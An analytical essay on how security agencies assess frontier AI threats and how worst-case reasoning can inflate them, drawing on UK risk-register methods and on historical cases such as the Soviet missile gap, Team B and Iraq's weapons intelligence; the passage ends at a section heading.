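# Security agency advice on frontier AI risk and the influence of worst-case threat assessment

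## Who advises governments on AI threats, and what a worst-case assessment is

Security agencies are the intelligence, defence, cyber-security and counter-espionage bodies that advise a government on threats. In recent years they have also advised on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This advice covers harm that criminals or foreign states might do with the models, and harm that the models might do themselves. It often takes the form of a worst-case assessment, which describes or plans for the most harmful outcome that the assessor thinks possible, whatever its probability. Emergency planners need such assessments, but problems arise when later readers mistake them for forecasts.

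Suppose an official tells a minister in a confidential briefing that a newly released model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water companies. The official wants the government to restrict the model. The minister cannot repeat the tests or ask an outside expert whether the claim is plausible, and she may not learn who supplied the intelligence. Her decision therefore depends mostly on how far she trusts the briefing.

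A minister's own knowledge of AI may not help much. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials and ran a simulated crisis with 16 senior officials. They found that decision-makers' technical knowledge of AI varied greatly. The exercise involved officials, not ministers, and the study examined AI as a tool for intelligence work rather than as a threat, though much the same people read both kinds of briefing.

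### The advisers and what each can see

In Hughes and colleagues' simplified account, British intelligence work has four overlapping stages. Somebody sets the questions, the intelligence agencies collect information, assessment bodies weigh it, and the finished product goes to decision-makers. The advisory channel is the whole route from finding to decision, including every summary and retelling along the way.

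In Britain, many assessment staff work in or alongside the Joint Intelligence Organisation, a body at the centre of government. They belong to a profession that, by the organisation's own count, has over 1,700 analysts. Their strength is comparing sources, such as an agent's report about a foreign AI programme, intercepted messages, company accounts and published research, and noticing where these disagree. They do not usually run AI models themselves, so they depend on people who do for technical claims.

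Signals-intelligence and cyber agencies intercept communications and defend networks. In Britain, GCHQ does this work, and its public-facing arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). These agencies see real attacks, which most commentators on AI do not. They see less clearly how much a model contributed, because malicious code that a person wrote with a model's help can look just like code that a person wrote alone. Their knowledge also reaches the public slowly, if at all. For example, the NCSC wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee about frontier AI models on 16 July, and Parliament published the letter, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), on 2 September.

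Defence ministries know about foreign armed forces. In the week before Russian troops entered Ukraine in 2022, the British ministry's assessment arm, Defence Intelligence, published President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter. Armies are easier to observe than AI models because they are large and have to move before they can attack. A trained model is a file, and a satellite photograph of the data centre that holds it gives little idea of what the model can do.

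State AI testers are the newest of these advisers. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, and the US Commerce Department has its own testing centre. Unlike spies or generals, their staff can give a model a task a hundred times and count the successes. But a test result covers only one model under the conditions of the test. It does not show who will use the model or against whom, and the testers have little to work with when a foreign developer keeps its best model private.

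### What goes into a threat assessment

The knowledge needed for an assessment comes from different sources, so it helps to examine its parts separately. For a malicious risk such as a cyber attack, British officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine these into one likelihood score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the procedure for the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, which is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register's current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

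In the water-company example, capability depends partly on uplift, which is the extra ability an attacker gains from the model compared with the tools he had before. A tester can measure something close to that. Intelligence agencies have to judge intent, meaning whether any group with the skill to use the model also wants to cut off a city's water. Exposure depends on whether the companies have repaired the flaws, which their own engineers probably know best. A briefing that moves straight from "the model can do this" to "we face this threat" therefore leaves out both intent and exposure.

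Then comes probability. Analysts rarely have the data for an exact figure, and loose words are worse than none, since one reader's "likely" is another's "possible". British intelligence bodies therefore use estimative language, a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range. UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current probability yardstick:

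| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The yardstick should also stop analysts from writing sentences that sound like judgements but commit them to nothing. The government's example is "if X were to occur then Y might happen". Much public writing about AI takes this form. For example, "AI could enable a novice to attack the power grid" is compatible with a probability of 60% or 0.001%.

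Analytic confidence describes how sound the basis for a judgement is, as distinct from how likely the event is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. An analyst can thus think an event highly likely with low confidence, because the evidence points one way but is thin or might soon change. Volatility, at least, should lower confidence in judgements about frontier AI, because new models replace the tested ones within months. Under the common standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for the craft of analysis, analysts should also explain how a judgement differs from the last published one and, where appropriate, name the evidence that would make them more or less certain.

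The yardstick uses "remote chance" for every probability from one in twenty down to one in a million or less, which is a serious weakness when assessing disasters. The National Risk Register uses finer bands at the low end: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Its likelihoods cover the next two years for malicious risks and the next five for accidents and natural hazards.

### Most likely, reasonable worst, worst imaginable

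Officials can describe the same danger as mild or severe, so a probability is only useful if everybody knows which version it refers to. In the most likely case, criminals use a new AI model to write better fraudulent emails and lock some office computers at a water company. In the worst imaginable case, every pumping station in the country fails at once during a drought and stays broken. What British planners call the reasonable worst case falls between these, and might be a city without safe water for a week. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk, after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

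Officials choose the worst-case scenario mostly by discussion. The department responsible for a risk drafts it with help from experts, industry and the intelligence community, independent groups review it, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and ministerial committees sign it off. A UK Parliament committee, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), called the result a subjective judgement, chosen somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, and a planning tool rather than a prediction. The British health security agency, UKHSA, gives much the same warning about its own scenarios. Because the choice is subjective, two careful officials could choose different scenarios without either being wrong.

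The 2026 pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, though the government says the share could be higher or lower. It puts the likelihood at 5% to 25% over five years. This is specific enough for a hospital manager to plan for and a sceptic to dispute. Older scenarios may have been less clear. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the same parliamentary committee, Sam Hilton complained that planners had based the influenza scenario on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, rather than on how bad influenza could get. If he was right, what looked like an assessment of the virus was partly a judgement about resources.

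There is no comparable public number for AI. The UK Government guide lists AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. The guide also mentions that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, but it gives no likelihood for an AI disaster as such. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence*, the responsible minister's written answer (Jarvis, 2026), referred to AI's existing place among the chronic risks.

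Another part of the government has considered a range of futures instead of a single bad one. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes scenarios running from a "slow burn" to a "take-off" by 2030, meant as a shared baseline for planning across departments. A range makes it harder to mistake the worst scenario for the expected one, but it doesn't settle how much a minister should give up to avoid the worst.

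### When a precaution pays

The standard answer is a comparison of expected values. A precaution pays if

p × L × r > C

where *p* is the probability of the harmful event, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss which the precaution would avert, and *C* the precaution's cost, in the same units as the loss.

In an invented example, an attack would cost 1,000, and a precaution costing 4 would avert half of that loss. If the probability of attack is 2%, the precaution's expected benefit is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 10, so the government has an expected net gain of 6. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected benefit is only 0.5, and the government has an expected net loss of 3.5. The break-even probability is the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert, which is 4/500, or 0.8%.

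Both of these probabilities are a "remote chance" on the yardstick. An analyst who followed the rules to the letter would use the same two words for a case in which the minister should act and for one in which she should not. (The register's bands would separate them.)

Worst-case reasoning means considering what would happen if the attack came, and then what would help, which in effect sets *p* to 1. The precaution then seems to be worth 500 when its true value is 10 or 0.5, so almost any proposal passes.

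Ignoring the probability often does no harm. Suppose the precaution is to repair known flaws in the water companies' software, at a cost of 0.2. The repair is worthwhile whether the probability is 2% or 0.1%, so someone who ignored the probability would reach the right decision with less effort. Now suppose the proposal is to ban a widely used model, at a cost of 40 in lost business and research. At 2%, the ban costs 30 more than it is expected to save. Someone reasoning from the worst case would still recommend it, because the worst-case loss of 500 is more than 40.

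Some precautions also change the probability of an attack. A rival state may mistake a defensive measure for preparation to attack and respond in kind, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. If a measure halves the damage of an attack from 1,000 to 500 but raises its probability from 2% to 5%, the expected loss rises from 20 to 25, and the measure's cost of 4 brings the total to 29. An adviser who has fixed *p* at 1 will miss this increase, because a probability cannot go above 1.

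A serious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows *p* for an intelligent enemy, who may attack precisely because the defenders thought an attack improbable. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* argues that past frequencies and available intelligence are poor guides to an unexpected attack, so a site's resilience depends on how secure it is, not on an estimated low probability. This is sensible advice for a single power station. It is less useful to a minister who has four hundred sites and the budget to protect thirty, because choosing among them involves some judgement of likelihood, even if it is never written down.

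Calculating a break-even point can partly make up for the lack of a reliable probability estimate. Analysts of airport body scanners, who had no reliable figure for the chance of an attack, worked out the minimum probability at which the machines would be worth their cost. It is easier to judge whether a probability is above 0.8% than to estimate it, and people whose estimates differ widely may still agree that it is above or below that threshold. This does not always settle the matter, because informed people's estimates for some AI scenarios differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the break-even point may fall in the middle of that range.

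### Why security advisers lean towards the worst

Although the rule is simple, advisers often leave the probability out, partly because they expect more blame for a missed warning than for a false alarm. After a disaster, an inquiry finds the memo that somebody ignored. After a false alarm, there is usually no inquiry, and the adviser can say that the precautions worked. An official who expects fifty times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm protects himself best by warning whenever the probability of the threat exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. He may do this without being dishonest or even aware of it. False alarms do sometimes lead to inquiries, as the British intelligence on Iraq's weapons did, but only after a war.

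A second pressure is that analysts can count missiles and test models but cannot directly observe intentions, which may also change quickly. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made this part of his portrait of the professional officer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He called the military ethic "conservative realism" and described it as pessimistic about human nature, concerned with power and centred on the nation. Huntington's officer judges other states by their capabilities because he considers their intentions too changeable to rely on, and he would rather overrate a danger than be unprepared. Huntington did not mean this as an insult, and he thought the same reasons made the officer wary of starting wars. *Democracy at Arms*, an Ashbrook Center essay on the book, presents the external threat as the "functional imperative", one of three forces that in Huntington's view shaped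 relations between soldiers and civilians in America.

Huntington also wanted a clear line between military and political judgement, and this part of his theory has held up less well. Small Wars Journal's *It’s Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) objects that all war is political and that an officer who tries to separate operations from politics will misunderstand both. The objection also applies to threat advice, because choosing which worst case to present to a minister implies a view about what the country should fear and spend money on. Applying a 1957 portrait of army officers to the computer scientists who test AI models is a stretch, though, and how far today's officials misjudge probabilities needs to be measured.

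Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to challenge any bias in the risk estimates, whether towards high or low scores. The register shows some of the most sensitive risks on its public chart only as groups, at the average position of everything in the group, so an outsider cannot dispute the score of any one of them. Panels from universities, industry and charities review the risks, which is a real check. The parliamentary committee nonetheless complained, in a press release carried by WiredGov, that "centralised and opaque" risk assessment had left Britain unprepared.

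Money matters too, though it is easy to read too much into the evidence. Six days after the 2026 register appeared, Defence Online (2026) told its defence-trade readers that formally recognising cyber attacks on water, data and police systems as national risks would speed up investment. Suppliers, then, treat the register as a guide to future spending. This does not show that officials wrote it with budgets in mind, but an agency seldom loses funding by describing a large threat.

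The resulting fault is called threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports. Political scientists have applied the idea mostly to arms races and terrorism. In *Terror, security, and money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) set out to weigh the risks, benefits and costs of American homeland security, a comparison that worst-case reasoning leaves out. Whether a threat has been inflated depends on the evidence at the time, not on the outcome. If an agency gives an attack a 10% chance and no attack comes, it has not inflated the threat, because nine in ten such warnings should end that way. Inflation occurs when someone drops the 10% or leaves "low confidence" out of the summary, which can happen anywhere along the advisory channel without anyone lying.

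### The case for thinking about the worst

The best argument for worst-case assessment is that rare disasters leave no record to reason from. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in twenty years. Frontier AI has a much shorter history. Even if the annual chance of an AI catastrophe were 20%, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting through three years without one. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, especially since the models change over that time.

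Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the parliamentary committee, told the trade magazine Professional Security that the British government had been advised before Covid-19 that a coronavirus pandemic would mean up to 100 deaths in the country. More than 140,000 people had died by the time he spoke. A planner who had pressed for a much worse scenario would have looked alarmist but been far closer to the truth. Hilton blames a general neglect of emerging risks and of risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, which led Britain to prepare for influenza and not for other new diseases. AI threats are also emerging, and their likelihood is hard to estimate.

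The same argument can be abused, because the absence of a record supports every scenario equally, including implausible ones. Planners therefore need a minimum probability. According to a document on the website of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the classified assessment requires, as a general rule, evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will occur in the next year. This threshold is deliberately very low, and it decides only whether a risk deserves attention. With the invented numbers used above, an attack of that probability would justify a precaution costing 0.005, which might be enough for writing a plan but far too little for a ban.

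## Estimates of Soviet missiles and the Team B exercise, 1957 to 1976

Worst-case assessments are usually hard to check, because when nothing happens the reason may be the precaution or luck. Two American assessments of the Soviet Union are easier to check because they included forecasts of how many weapons the Soviets would build, and historians now know roughly how many they did build. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap". In 1976, a panel of outsiders called Team B told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that it was underestimating Soviet power and misreading Soviet aims.

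### Five hundred missiles

American analysts had already overcounted Soviet bombers. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have circled the reviewing stand in different formations at a 1955 air display. Observers concluded that there were at least 20 bombers and, allowing for others out of service, assumed a fleet of up to 40.

Missiles were harder to count. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. The CIA, the State Department and the armed services pooled their views in National Intelligence Estimates. They judged that December, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), that the Soviet Union could probably have 500 ICBMs in service two or at most three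 years after its first ten. Briefing notes in the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

The Army, the Navy and the State Department had also agreed to the figure of 500 missiles, which people often remember as the Air Force's. The analysts had defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles, arbitrarily as they admitted, and then worked out how soon the Soviet Union could produce and deploy that many, so the figure wasn't really a forecast. They repeated it in August 1958 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate available from the Office of the Historian. In a footnote, they warned that the number did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. They also had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missile.

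### From factory capacity to production plan

By February 1960, the agencies were forecasting what the Soviet Union would build, as well as what it could build. They expected it to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, with the Army and Navy at the bottom of that range, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified in-house CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, explains that the low projections were based on the output of one factory and the high projections on the output of two.

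This step failed because a factory's capacity limits how many missiles it can make but does not show how many the government wants. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was reliable but huge. It needed enormous support facilities, and crews could not leave it fuelled for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts took the continued test firings as the best evidence that deployment would follow, though the same rocket was also the main launcher for the Soviet space programme. Parkinson and Potter regard the analysts' ignorance of the Soviet decision as the estimate's major flaw.

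The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the February 1960 estimate because he thought it too low for the later years. He forecast 500 ICBMs by mid-1962, 385 of them on launchers. He argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and that neither cost nor practical difficulty would stop them. The September 1961 dissent by his successor's office, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), lists the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" as an indication that it had a substantial missile force, although a government that was bluffing would have behaved the same way.

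The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. Advisers who prefer to overrate an enemy are easily deceived by this kind of bluff. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax.

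### The missing launch sites

If the forecasts were right, the Soviet Union should have had launch sites. In early 1960, a working group from several agencies examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed one, the known test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was possible, since U-2 spy planes had never photographed large parts of the country.

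But a missile force leaves other traces. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the question, learned from American contractors what a large deployment involved, and Inlow estimated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in the photography might hide a launch site, but they could hardly explain the absence of all the other signs. In August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* that the other agencies were setting aside negative evidence and therefore overestimating.

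A small calculation shows what the two sides were disagreeing about. Suppose an analyst thinks a large missile programme and a tiny one equally probable, and that a tiny one would always escape notice. If a large one would escape notice only one time in ten, its probability after a fruitless search is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If a large programme would escape notice eight times in ten, a failed search lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 44%. The CIA's two analysts were in effect arguing for something like the lower figure and the Air Force for the higher. Both figures are below the analyst's starting 50%, so on these assumptions a failed search cannot be evidence for a threat, though it may be only weak evidence against one.

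### Congress, the election and the American build-up

In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future. In January 1960, his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called in the CIA director, Allen Dulles, to explain why the method had changed. Dulles insisted that his analysts also had more evidence than before. The new method was better, but it came in an election year and helped an administration under attack for weak defences, so it was easy to suspect a political motive.

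Air Force generals criticised President Eisenhower's defence policy in public. Parkinson and Potter name Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy among the senators who supported the generals. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign and won, with Johnson as his running mate.

Satellite photographs ended the argument. In August 1960, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space, and by the summer of 1961 better photographs showed missile complexes under construction. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. Later analysis put the true number in mid-1961 at four. The table compares the forecasts with the later counts from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 forecasts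 for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed range, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Majority, September 1961 | 10–25 (that September) | 75–125 |
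| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

Every agency's 1960 estimate was too high, including that of the Army and Navy, whose figure for mid-1961 was more than twelve times the later count. Once the agencies had photographs, most of them forecast the 1963 force well. The Soviet threat was nevertheless real. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most within range of Western Europe, and the new evidence supported the earlier figures for these missiles.

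Kennedy's government sped up production of the Polaris submarine-launched missile and expanded capacity to build Minuteman, a land-based ICBM. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles. The missile gap cannot explain all of this growth, because Eisenhower had begun both programmes and Kennedy continued to expand the force after he knew that the gap did not exist. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

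An article in Foreign Policy in autumn 2026 compared the episode with today's AI race. According to a Russian-language account on the Azerbaijani news site Minval, the article warns that Washington may be making a more basic mistake this time by measuring the wrong thing. It says American policy focuses on how capable the leading models are, while China judges its progress by how widely people and firms use AI. The article attributes the forecast of 500 missiles to the Air Force and dates it to 1960, but the forecast was a joint one and its range of dates only began in mid-1960.

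### Wohlstetter's charge

The Soviet Union did eventually build a large ICBM force, and this time American officials underestimated it. In a 1974 article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, compared official forecasts made after the missile gap with what the Soviet Union had later deployed, and argued that the forecasts had been systematically too low. He and his allies blamed the CIA.

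He was largely right about the number of missiles in the 1960s. The 1972 arms agreement left the United States with 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, far more than Washington had expected a few years earlier. However, his comparison began after the great overestimate, so it could not show that the CIA always erred on the low side. An undercount in the 1960s also did not prove that the estimates of the mid-1970s were too low, or show why Soviet leaders wanted the missiles.

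### How the CIA got a Team B

In 1975, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who review intelligence for the White House, asked the CIA for a competing assessment. CIA Director William Colby refused, doubting that an ad hoc group could do a more thorough job than the whole intelligence community. President Ford dismissed Colby that November, for reasons historians still debate. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the competing assessment in May 1976 against the advice of his senior analysts.

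Sixteen outside experts, divided into three panels, received the same secret data as the CIA's own team. Two panels examined the technical questions of low-altitude air defence and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, examined Soviet strategy and aims. The name Team B now usually refers to this panel alone. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had been warning of Soviet military strength for decades. Paul Warnke, who became head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1977, complained that every member had made a career of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm. Bush did not set up a matching panel to argue that the CIA was exaggerating the threat.

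### Reading intentions from doctrine

Pipes accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. American strategists mostly believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter one. Pipes argued that Soviet military doctrine treated nuclear war as something to fight and win. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was building accurate missiles with several powerful warheads each, which were better suited to attacking underground missile silos than cities. He inferred that Soviet leaders thought victory was possible and were seeking the forces to achieve it.

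This was a reasonable challenge to an assumption that the CIA's analysts might not have examined. But as the political scientist Richard Betts later pointed out, a country's plans for fighting a war do not establish whether its leaders want one, or would risk one to gain something else. Soviet military doctrine was plainly offensive, and according to Betts almost nobody disputed this. There was much more evidence that the political leaders meant to avoid nuclear war at nearly any cost. Pipes also compared Soviet war plans with American public statements about deterrence, when the fair comparison would have been with American war plans.

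Team B reasoned about submarines as the Air Force had about the missing launch sites, and took that reasoning further. American missile submarines were valuable because the Soviet navy could not find them. The panel examined whether the Soviets could detect submarines without relying on sound, and found much research but no deployed system. It wrote that this absence was hard to understand and might mean that the Soviets had already deployed something that American intelligence had not seen.

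The research was some evidence that a system might exist, but by the arithmetic above, the failure to find one added none. A failed search lowers the probability of a system that would be even slightly visible, and leaves the probability unchanged if the system would be completely invisible. (Concealment came up again as an explanation for missing evidence in the case of Iraq's weapons.) The US Navy did withhold its own data from both Team B and the CIA, and the panel admitted that it needed more information to judge the extent of Soviet progress. It also insisted that the probability of advanced Soviet research was greater than zero, but that is true of almost anything and doesn't help in deciding how many submarines to build.

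### The Backfire forecast and Pipes's defence

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Again reasoning from capacity, the panel also wanted the CIA to treat the Backfire as a long-range strategic bomber because of its potential range and armament, whatever its actual mission.

Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the arms control agency after the exercise, reviewed Team B's specific claims about weapons and judged them all wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution reached nearly the same verdict, adding that Team B's mistaken "corrections" to the official estimates always made the danger look greater. Honest mistakes should include underestimates as well as overestimates, so this pattern suggests bias. However, the number of errors makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a single mistaken assumption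 about Soviet aims could have produced most of them.

Pipes defended the exercise for the rest of his life. In 2003, he said that the panel had dealt only with Soviet nuclear strategy and that later evidence had completely proved the panel right. The historian Derek Leebaert agreed that Russian sources supported Team B on the key issues, but conceded that its report contained mistakes. He added that CIA analysts had given way on the essential points about Soviet war strategy when the two teams met in 1976.

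This defence covers only part of the report. A whole section criticised the CIA's estimates of particular weapons, including the Backfire, and reading Soviet doctrine correctly doesn't make Team B's own forecasts about those weapons any more accurate. And if Betts is right that hardly anyone denied that Soviet doctrine was offensive, Team B's strongest argument was about the least disputed question.

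Somebody leaked Team B's findings to the press shortly after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election in November 1976. Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence and politics, finds that Team B strongly influenced that year's official estimate. Its conclusions then provided much of the intellectual case for the American arms build-up of the late 1970s and 1980s. The build-up was well under way before anyone could check the report's bomber figures for 1984 against the actual number.

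### When outsiders helped

Unlike Team B, the outside panel that reviewed estimates during the missile gap improved them. In August 1959, Dulles called in a group under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. Its members came from the armed services and missile contractors, and many had professional reasons to take Soviet missiles seriously. The year before, the panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but only 15 had taken place by the time it met. The members concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, and the official estimate adopted their view. In September 1961, a largely new Hyland panel found no more than 25 working launch pads and advised the government to lower its estimate of the threat.

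Hyland's group had a narrow question and an earlier prediction that could be proved wrong. Pipes's group was examining Soviet aims, which no early count could settle, and its members largely agreed on the answer before they began. Rovner thinks the idea of Team B was sound but blames the decision to give control to declared critics of the official view. Bush came to believe that the process was easy to manipulate. These are plausible reasons for the difference, but two panels are too few to show which mattered. Even Hyland's panel was far from accurate in 1959, when it thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962. The actual number of launchers in the summer of 1962 was 38.

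Dissent inside the government is also hard to interpret. The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates of Soviet missiles, but Parkinson and Potter observe that each service's dissenting footnotes in 1960 supported its short-term interests. A larger Soviet force would have justified the Air Force's bombers and land-based ICBMs, while the Army and Navy stood to gain from a smaller one. Every service had a motive, so Eisenhower could not have found the best estimate by looking for advisers without one.

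## Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003, and the reforms that followed

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 and overestimated the country's weapons programmes in 2002. In November 1990, they thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and United Nations inspectors revealed a programme far more advanced than any intelligence service had believed. In October 2002, most of the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and all of them wrongly judged that it had chemical and biological weapons.

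The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, published in March 2005, is the fullest American account of the second error. The presidential commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, had seen every document the agencies used.

### The lesson of 1991

American analysts had thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents before the war. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres, some of which it had put into bombs and missile warheads.

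For the rest of the decade, the analysts were suspicious but fairly careful. In 1997, they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, and admitted that they could not tell whether that period had begun. Inspections ended in 1998, and in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. But by 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

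That experience justified some change of view, since Iraq had shown that it could hide a large programme. But the analysts went wrong, as Team B had over Soviet submarine detection, by treating missing or contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. CIA nuclear specialists told the WMD Commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. They had almost no human sources on the subject, so they were unlikely to change their minds.

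### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, came to the same view.

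Everybody agreed that the tubes could be made into centrifuges. Many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, much as their predecessors had inferred Soviet weapons plans from factory capacity. It would have been more useful to compare the tubes with those in Iraq's rockets, and the facts were available. Iraq had declared rockets to inspectors in 1996 that used tubes of the same dimensions and alloy.

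The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, nonetheless called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had reported them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Iraqis had copied, but the CIA refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

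The analysts found even the price suspicious, because they thought paying up to $17.50 a tube showed how important the purchase was. But an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube with looser specifications. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

### The informant

Almost all the intelligence about mobile factories for biological weapons came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball". He spoke to German intelligence, which passed what he said to the Americans but would not let them question him. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed nearly 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to check his story, because its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought checking was the analysts' job.

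Largely because of these reports, the agencies went from judging that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to concluding, with high confidence, that it had them. In April 2002, another foreign service warned the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite photographs also showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile factories used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive foreign observers.

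That autumn, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief says he passed this on but thought it "no big deal", since he assumed there were other sources. In December, one of his subordinates argued at a heated meeting that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. An analyst from the agency's weapons centre replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and her view seems to have prevailed.

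Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, held long meetings at CIA headquarters to remove doubtful material from his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council, but nobody told him about the doubts about Curveball. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director before the speech, but the deputy director says he remembers no such warning. The WMD Commission could not determine which account was correct. It found that some officials had known about the doubts without realising how much depended on Curveball, and that some in the weapons centre had known both.

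The agencies told policymakers that they had several sources on the mobile factories, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. The DIA had declared one of these three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts kept using it.

### The October estimate and its dissenters

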